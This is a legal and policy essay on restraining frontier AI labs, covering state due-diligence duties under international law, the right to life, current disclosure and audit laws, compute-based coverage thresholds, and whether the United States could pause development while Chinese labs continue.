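Customary law matters most where states have signed no treaty. Its rules on cross-border harm began with a case about a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and set limits on how the smelter could operate. In 1949 the ICJ ruled against Albania after mines in its waters killed 44 British sailors. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned anyone. It said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

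A lab's home state might owe a similar duty to countries that the lab's models could harm. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says international law "arguably" imposes such a duty for AI agents, which are systems that act with little human supervision. States would have to try to prevent or reduce harm to people and companies abroad, whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2023) also examines due diligence obligations as a way of managing AI's risks.

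The ICJ's climate opinion is the most detailed recent statement of what due diligence requires. The UN General Assembly requested it in March 2023, and all 15 judges adopted it in July 2025. It is not formally binding, but the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright says it carries substantial legal, political and moral weight.

The judges said that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate private companies' emissions, whether or not those emissions count as acts of the state. They were replying to governments that had denied responsibility for what private companies emit. A government can break international law by not passing the rules needed to limit emissions from companies under its jurisdiction. It must also monitor and enforce its rules, assess risks, and sometimes notify and consult other states before a harmful activity goes ahead. Rich and technically capable states must do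 more than others.

Much of this reasoning would apply equally well to AI. A state's responsibility for failing to control private actors extends beyond pollution. On this point, the United Nations court cited its 1980 judgment against Iran, whose government had failed to protect the American embassy in Tehran from militants. AI labs would in some ways be an easier case than greenhouse gases, because a few companies in two countries build most frontier models, while billions of people contribute to climate change.

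However, the court described a duty to prevent significant harm to the *environment*. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a foreign hospital, the environment is unharmed. The Albanian case covers a wider range of harm, but it concerned a government that knew about a specific danger. A lawyer would have to combine the two lines of cases, and no international court has yet done this for AI.

The evidence is also weaker for AI than for climate change. The court called the standard of care for the climate "stringent" partly because the risk is "indisputably established", and relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The nearest equivalent for AI is the work of Bengio and colleagues, who record serious disagreement among experts about loss of control. This doesn't release governments from the duty altogether. The court said that the required care rises with both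 the probability and the severity of the harm, and that states should not delay preventive action because of scientific uncertainty. A state falls short if it disregards plausible indications of risk, and the court also expects states to look for the relevant scientific information themselves.

Another difficulty is that greenhouse gases had already done significant harm when the ICJ gave its climate opinion. In a 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia, the court held that a state must act as soon as it learns of a serious risk of genocide, but breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide then takes place. If judges treated AI the same way, they could not find a government in breach for failing to prevent an AI catastrophe until it had happened. The climate opinion partly supports the opposite view, since the judges listed failure to regulate and failure to assess risks as possible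 breaches in themselves.

Applied to AI, the opinion best supports a duty to investigate. The American government would have a hard time justifying knowing nothing about what its labs' strongest models can do. Any particular compute threshold, or a duty to stop a particular training run, would be much harder to derive from the opinion.

### The argument from the right to life

Druzin and colleagues, who are law professors in Hong Kong, think that international law already goes further. They argue that states must regulate AI now because it might cause human extinction. Their argument rests on three premises:

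1. The precautionary principle is part of general international law.
2. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, including threats that private companies create.
3. A sufficiently grave threat triggers this obligation even when scientists disagree about whether the threat is real.

**Precaution as general law.** The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues find the principle in treaties on the climate, the sea and biodiversity, and in agreements on chemicals and food safety. They conclude that it now extends beyond the environment.

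The best objection is that no international court has clearly said so. A World Trade Organization panel on genetically modified products found in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether the precautionary principle was general international law. Arie Trouwborst, a legal scholar who believes that precaution can require governments to act, concluded in 2007 that the principle covers only the environment in general international law. Druzin and colleagues answer that the principle was always meant to protect people, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns. That is a good reason for states to extend the principle to AI, but it does not show that they have, and customary law depends on what states do and accept as binding.

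The climate opinion partly supports the argument. The judges used precaution as a guide to what other duties require rather than as a separate obligation. Precaution could therefore strengthen a duty to protect life, but only if such a duty already exists.

**The right to life as a duty to protect.** This premise has better support. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life, and the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors it, says that states must guard against reasonably foreseeable threats. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 nearby residents. The court has since held that governments must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. National courts can enforce such duties. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court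 relied partly on the right to life when it ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

The most serious objection is that a state owes human rights duties mainly to people on its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction, and a person in Brazil harmed by an American model is neither on US territory nor under US jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that states can be responsible for damage abroad that originates in their territory. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend states' responsibility in this way for climate change, in a case six young Portuguese people brought against Portugal and 32 other countries.

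The objection is much weaker for extinction, because the victims would include everyone in the lab's home country. A more practical problem is that neither the United States nor China, the main host countries, has accepted much outside enforcement of the right to life. The United States ratified the covenant with a declaration that its courts cannot apply the main articles directly, and China signed in 1998 but has never ratified. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary law and so binds every state. Even if they are right, both countries could accept the basic right and reject the committee's broad reading of it.

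In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights considered a case in which a teacher had shot a pupil and killed the pupil's father. It held that the police would have breached the right to life only if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to identified people. An uncertain risk to all of humanity falls far short of that standard. The American law professor John McGinnis argues that regulation of AI's existential risk should wait until governments know more, because that risk is uncertain while AI's benefits are certain.

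Druzin and colleagues reply that courts no longer apply this test to dangers that affect the public at large. They cite a 2022 case in which the Human Rights Committee considered the danger to Torres Strait Islanders from sea level rise over the next 10 to 15 years. They also quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose criticism of precaution McGinnis relies on. Sunstein accepts that a large margin of safety makes sense when a possible catastrophe has no calculable probability.

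These sources give only limited support for a duty to restrain AI labs. In Istanbul, experts had warned about the methane two years before the explosion, and nobody doubted that methane could explode. Druzin and colleagues themselves place AI among the risks whose very existence scientists dispute. In the Torres Strait case, the committee decided that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to home and family life and to their culture, but not their right to life. Sunstein's recommendation to policymakers does not show what the law requires.

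Their argument would be stronger if it concerned less extreme disasters. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers have said they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. A government that has read such a statement can hardly claim later that an attack was unforeseeable. The ordinary test of a reasonably foreseeable threat might be enough to establish its duty to act, without the precautionary principle.

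Even if every premise is true, it follows only that states must regulate AI. Courts usually let governments choose how to protect life, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work. A government might comply without restraining its labs, by making them publish safety plans and report incidents.

### Who can complain, and what they can win

Suppose criminals use an American lab's model to shut down the power grid of a small country, and the United States has never supervised the lab. If that lack of supervision breached a duty of due diligence, the United States would have to start meeting the duty, even if no one could prove what damage the breach had caused. It might also have to promise not to repeat the failure, and it would owe compensation for any damage the failure caused.

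The small country would struggle most to prove causation. The ICJ requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between a state's wrongful act and the damage. The country would have to show that proper supervision would probably have prevented the attack, even though the criminals might have used another model. Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that responsibility is hard to assign because AI systems are opaque and many companies in different countries may help build and deploy them. Just Security points out that states also usually answer only for foreseeable harm, and AI agents may act unpredictably.

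A country that has suffered no damage can complain only about breaches of certain duties. In the climate opinion, the United Nations court held that every state may object when another breaks its customary duty to protect the climate, because all states share an interest in the atmosphere. An unharmed state can demand an end to the breach and compensation for the victims, but no compensation for itself. No court has ruled that supervising AI labs is a duty of this kind. An AI treaty could avoid the question by giving every party the right to complain when any other party breaks it.

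An injured state also needs a court that can hear its complaint, and the ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has not given one. If a state ignores a judgment, the other party can turn to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. An injured state may also take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards the state that wronged it, perhaps by restricting trade. A small country that restricted trade with the United States would probably do more harm to itself than to the United States.

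Individuals have even fewer options against the two main hosts, the United States and China. Neither country lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and neither is subject to the European or Inter-American human rights courts. People in Britain can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights once they have tried the British courts. A right-to-life case over Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, therefore has a clearer path than one over OpenAI or DeepSeek.

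Countries without frontier labs could still seek an ICJ opinion through the UN General Assembly. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state with about 300,000 people, led the campaign for the climate opinion, which the court delivered 28 months after the Assembly voted to request it. The Assembly could ask what states must do about the labs in their jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China could veto the request. The opinion would not be binding, but judges could cite it in national courts, and governments could use it in negotiations.

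## What a national restraint can consist of

A government can regulate its frontier labs with measures that range in strictness from requiring labs to publish information about their safety work to making it a crime to build certain models.

### From disclosure to a ban

| Measure | What the lab must do | When it can cost the lab time or a model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Publish safety plans and tell officials about accidents | Never, if the lab reports honestly |
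| Outside audit | Let an independent examiner check its safety work | Only if a bad result has legal consequences |
| Approval before release | Get permission to deploy a finished model | After training |
| Approval before training | Get permission to start a large training run | Before training |
| Cap on training compute | Keep every run below a fixed size | Whenever it wants a larger run |
| Ban | Not build a certain kind of model | Always |

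The second row covers both disclosure and restraint. An audit is a restraint if the lab may not release its model until the auditor is satisfied, and a form of disclosure if the lab may carry on whatever the auditor finds.

Some laws let a lab release a model without prior approval, but require it to reduce the model's risks and allow a regulator to take the model off the market later. These laws are also restraints because they set conditions on the release, though withdrawal comes too late for open-weight models.

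A country could require labs to get approval before they release a model, as most countries do for new medicines, or before they train it, as the United States generally does for building nuclear reactors. Approval before training covers dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the weights or harm from internal use. But officials would have to rely on the lab's plans and the behaviour of earlier models, because the new model wouldn't exist yet.

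Officials would not have to make that judgement under a cap on training compute, because the cap would apply to every large run however careful the lab is. No country has such a cap, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed treaty limits well below the thresholds in current laws. A cap would have to fall over time to keep the same effect. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the performance of a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train could be matched two years later with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

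### Where current measures fall

| Measure | Status | What it covers | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | The six companies that signed | Outside audit, by promise only |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Disclosure |
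| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Outside audit |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP that meet further conditions | Mild restraint: a duty to reduce risks |
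| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 | General-purpose models, with stricter rules above 10²⁵ FLOP | Restraint: a duty to reduce risks, and a power to withdraw models |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | In force since 15 August 2023 | Public services that could influence opinion | Approval before release, in practice |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A bill, introduced in September 2026 | Systems with certain capabilities | Approval before release, a pause and a ban |

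California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

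SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but it doesn't define how much risk is too much. If a lab's framework promises to pause training when a model fails a certain test, the Attorney General could sue the lab for continuing. However, the lab can remove the promise from its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The earlier SB 1047 would have gone further. Its final text barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. It also required them to have a shutdown capability in place before they began training a model.

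New York's RAISE Act lost a similar provision. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. The law still requires developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), by the trade publication The Paypers, puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million.

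Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor may find problems that a lab has missed or kept quiet about, but finding them would not by itself delay a model.

**The White House.** The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text sets out four layers of control:

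- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, but the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

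According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in December that each would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no date by which they must finish, so a company could meet every deadline before any outsider had reached a conclusion about its models.

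A June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), offers a second voluntary check. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials cannot block a release, and the order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

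The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), a model can fall into this class because of its capabilities or through a decision by the European Commission, and the Act presumes it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

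A provider can release such a model without permission, but the Commission can examine it, demand measures against a serious risk, or order it off the market. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

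**South Korea.** The AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to report the results to the science ministry. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation. This is a restraint on paper, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A frontier lab would hardly notice a fine that small, although it might still obey to keep its Korean customers.

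China's Interim Measures require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which covers nearly any popular chatbot. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration and its provincial offices test a model before they register it, so a company can't launch until they are satisfied. Of the countries that host leading labs, China comes closest to requiring approval before release.

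However, the approval concerns somewhat different dangers. China's cybersecurity standards committee published technical requirements in 2024 under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Most risks on the committee's list involve political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. A model could pass and still be able to help attack a foreign power grid. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they do not cover training or most internal use.

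### The bills in Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines three of the stricter measures. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public deployment, and superintelligence would remain illegal.

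*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that is capable of disempowering humanity. People who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face forced dissolution (the "corporate death penalty"). A new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built.

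The bill's widest provision covers six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The sponsors' own press release described current models as able to hack into computers and automate research. The piece concludes that the bill would outlaw the models frontier labs are building today.

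That conclusion seems right on the wording Reason quotes. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That may be true of a program that reads X-rays, but it doesn't help a lab whose main product writes software and runs experiments. The ban on precursors would probably stop frontier development well before anyone reached superintelligence. Some supporters may want that, but it is a much larger step than the bill's title suggests. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and thought it might attract Republicans. He would still need to define the term, which the existing bill uses once without defining.

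The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, is milder. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to legislation. Developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying such a system. According to the copy of the bill on congress.wiki, the programme would also prepare options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, and the responsible secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight. Congress would thus decide on stronger restraints after it had the test results.

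Sanders has also proposed halting the construction of new AI data centres. The Office of Sen. Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill from March 2026, would limit the growth of the country's computing power without anyone having to measure a training run. But labs could keep training on existing machines, and might outbid hospitals and universities for them.

### Models or companies as the trigger

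Most of these measures use training compute to decide which models they cover. According to Caputo, this appealed to lawmakers because it let officials roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources that went into it, as long as labs improved their models mainly through larger pre-training runs. Officials also had to watch only a few rich companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

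Then labs found other ways to improve their models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming, and better still with more time to compute. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models on the same subjects, yet almost certainly used less training compute than SB 1047's threshold. A lab can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and a rule based on the size of each model doesn't account for what they can do as a group.

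Training-compute thresholds can cover too much as well as too little. As computing becomes cheaper, ordinary companies will eventually train models above a fixed threshold, and a small regulator would have to spread its attention across all of them. An official body could keep raising the threshold, but it would need to know how much training compute still matters.

Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a lab should count the computing that produces artificial training data, or a failed run that it restarts from a saved copy. If a model keeps learning after release, all of its use might count as training. And if a lab uses a covered model to invent a more efficient design, a new model using that design could be more capable and still fall below the threshold. Each question has several reasonable answers, so two states with the same threshold could cover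 different models, and labs would have a reason to prefer whichever count kept them below it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover companies rather than individual models. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They compare labs with banks. Regulators approve medicines one at a time because a pill seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make its products risky overnight. A lab is more like the bank, since much of the danger depends on things that aren't properties of a single model, such as how the lab guards its technical secrets, screens its staff and connects its models to one another.

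A spending trigger has practical advantages too. Companies change more slowly than models, legislators can understand a budget, and a high threshold exempts start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected such a law to cover five to ten American firms.

Spending also has weaknesses as a measure. A company could stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among affiliates or describing it as something else. A lab that copied others' methods might become dangerous while spending less than $1 billion. Revenue, which California and New York use, is a worse measure than spending. Safe Superintelligence, an American lab founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling a product. With enough compute, it would be a frontier developer under SB 53, but the duties for large developers would not apply to it until it had substantial revenue.

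Lawmakers could instead base coverage on dangerous capabilities, as the Sanders and Casar bill does, which comes closest to what people are worried about. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a lab might then avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring it under the law. The bill partly addresses this by punishing reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a lab that refused to test could still be guilty. But a prosecutor would have to prove what the lab should have suspected. Dangerous capabilities may also appear only during training, which is too late to decide who needs permission to start.

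Regulating particular uses of AI would avoid these problems but create others. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill under which an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users also can't easily detect when a model is deceiving them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for company-based triggers is strongest for disclosure, audits and security, which concern the whole organisation. It is weaker for stricter measures, such as requiring official approval for training runs. Officials would need to know which of a lab's thousands of experiments require approval, and they can't tell that from the company's spending. They can tell from each run's planned compute, which the lab knows before it starts. A law could use spending to decide which companies it covers and compute to decide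 which of their runs need permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan are open to mixtures of this general kind, and SB 53 already combines compute with revenue.

### A training run near the line

Lawyers and engineers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text that it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which makes six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens therefore needs

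6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

About 28,000 H100-class chips running at 40% of their top speed could perform 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is nearly ten times the EU's training-compute threshold and 4% below the 10²⁶ threshold that California, New York and South Korea use.

Now suppose the lab improves the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. This adds 10% to the training compute, or 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of 1.056 × 10²⁶. The model has crossed the line only if the law counts this later training.

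| Law | What it counts | Before the extra 10% | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Work meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and making artificial data | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁵, with no new duties |
| California SB 53 | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes | Below 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| New York RAISE Act | The same as California, after the amendments | Below 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
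| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Cumulative training compute | Below 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶, but other conditions also apply |

Ten percent is realistic for post-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in mid-2025 that post-training took 10 to 20% of a model's total training compute, and they expected the share to grow. Here even 4.2% would be enough to reach 10²⁶.

California's law covers a developer from the start of training if it intends to use enough compute, so the lab can't avoid the law by delaying the final stage. It has a better chance if it uses the extra 10% to run an older model that writes artificial training data. The EU counts that compute, but California's text doesn't mention it, so the lab could argue that its new model used only 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the lab instead uses the extra compute after release, to run the model for longer on each question, none of the four laws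 clearly counts it.

Another company might do the extra training on an open-weight model. The Commission's guidelines generally treat that company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, in this case 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 53 sets no such fraction. On one reading, the original run's compute counts toward the company's total, so a start-up that adds only a little training could unintentionally become a frontier developer.

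Measurement is less exact than these totals suggest. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, and this model is only 4% from the 10²⁶ line, so two honest engineers could put it on different sides. The consequences are fairly small under current laws, since a Californian lab that crosses the line must publish a report but doesn't need permission. Under a law that required approval before training, the same 4% could determine whether the lab was allowed to start.

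### What could stop a training run today

No AI law in force in the United States, the EU or South Korea clearly lets an official halt a training run because the model might be dangerous. The American state laws can punish a lab for hiding information or breaking its own framework, but only with financial penalties. The accord and the June executive order don't bind anyone outside the government.

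If a lab were training a new version of a model it already sold in Europe, the European Commission could try to demand a pause by citing the lab's duty under the AI Act to reduce serious risks, which extends to development. Nobody has tested this argument, and the Commission's explicit power is to take a model off the market.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer. Labs that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with development only if they judge a model's serious risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta refused. But each lab makes this judgement itself, using criteria it largely writes.

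South Korea's minister can order a company to stop violating the AI Basic Act, and might in principle be able to order a developer to suspend training until it has assessed the risks. A lab with no staff or machines in the country could easily ignore such an order because the fine is small.

China's rules on generative AI don't cover a model in training, but its government can intervene in companies much more broadly than those rules provide. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. An instruction from senior officials would probably be enough to stop a training run at Alibaba or DeepSeek. That power isn't tied to any published safety standard, so neither the lab nor a foreign government could predict when officials would use it.

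An American president who wanted to stop a training run quickly would have to stretch laws written for other purposes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze transactions in which foreigners have an interest, which might cover a lab with foreign investors or suppliers. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', and could perhaps be used to occupy a cloud company's chips. But Congress wrote that act to get things made, and a lab would have good grounds to challenge its use to stop something from being made. A court might suspend the order while it heard the case, and the run could finish in that time.

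## Whether a country should restrain its labs alone

Suppose the American government had clear legal power to halt a dangerous training run. It might still hesitate, because Chinese labs could carry on while American ones stood still. The argument against acting alone has four steps:

1. If one country restrains its labs, its rivals will continue.
2. The rivals will catch up and take the lead.
3. Their lead would be worse than one's own.
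4. So restraint gains nothing.

Most of the evidence concerns an American pause, since American labs are ahead and have the most to lose by stopping.

### Whether rivals would continue

Politicians in the United States and China talk about AI as a contest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that America should beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. President Xi Jinping told China's Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and that the country had to master advanced chips and basic software. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reported in September 2026 that both countries were still racing to build more powerful models.

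What China does while America races is weak evidence of what it would do if America stopped. America has not tried stopping. Beijing also makes its decisions in private, so Abiri has to infer its motives from speeches and rule changes, such as the removal of a blanket licensing requirement from the 2023 measures on generative AI.

At least one Chinese lab has accepted a short delay for safety. In August 2026 Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, announced that it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A two-week delay is much less than a pause in development, and Z.ai still planned to publish the weights.

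Biological weapons offer a mixed precedent for acting alone. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and his decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention three years later. The United States lost little when the Soviet Union broke the convention, because American officials thought the weapons had little military value, but they would not say that about frontier AI.

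The first premise is false for rivals in the same country. Much of the pressure on OpenAI comes from Anthropic and Google, and one American law could slow all three at once. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to slow down together even if the United States can't reach a deal with China (*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, 2026).

### How long they would take to catch up

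In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimated that a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they thought the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They based both estimates on public comparisons of models' test scores.

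Several organizations have measured the gap since then. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 against earlier American models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrated on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability.

| Source | Chinese models | Ability | How far behind |
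|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best at each date, 2023 to 2025 | General | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

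MIRI's figure of six months therefore still looks about right for general ability and slightly too long for hacking. In a November report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Americans could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Its main example was an American lab's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Frontier models had improved since then. British and American officials tested another Chinese model in July for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and it did much worse than the latest frontier models.

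Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller, but a few per cent can be a large difference. Stanford HAI's latest survey found that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%. For comparison, GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, and the whole improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was about 8 points, or roughly 5%.

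These figures leave out the stronger models that labs keep in-house, so the real American lead may be longer, unless Chinese labs' in-house models are just as far ahead of their released ones.

The length of the lead also isn't quite the same as the time a pause would gain. As tilmanr and Schaeffer point out, what matters is how the gap would change if American labs slowed down, and Chinese labs might then slow down too. Let *g* be the American lead in months of normal progress, and let *a* and *c* be the American and Chinese rates of progress during the slowdown, where 1 is the normal rate. If *c* is greater than *a*, then

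months until China draws level = *g* ÷ (*c* − *a*).

If the United States has a six-month lead and pauses completely (*a* = 0) while Chinese progress continues at its normal rate (*c* = 1), China catches up in six months. If Chinese progress falls to half its normal rate, China catches up in twelve months. If American labs slow to half speed instead of stopping, and Chinese labs slow to three-quarters, catching up takes 6 ÷ 0.25 = 24 months. The formula is crude, but it shows that slowing down may preserve a lead for much longer than stopping.

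Chinese labs would probably slow down if American labs did, partly because they learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted this way, sometimes through fraudulent accounts. tilmanr and Schaeffer say Chinese labs also benefit from smuggled American chips, espionage and researchers returning from the United States. If American models stopped improving, Chinese labs would have less to copy, and finding new methods is usually harder than following someone else's.

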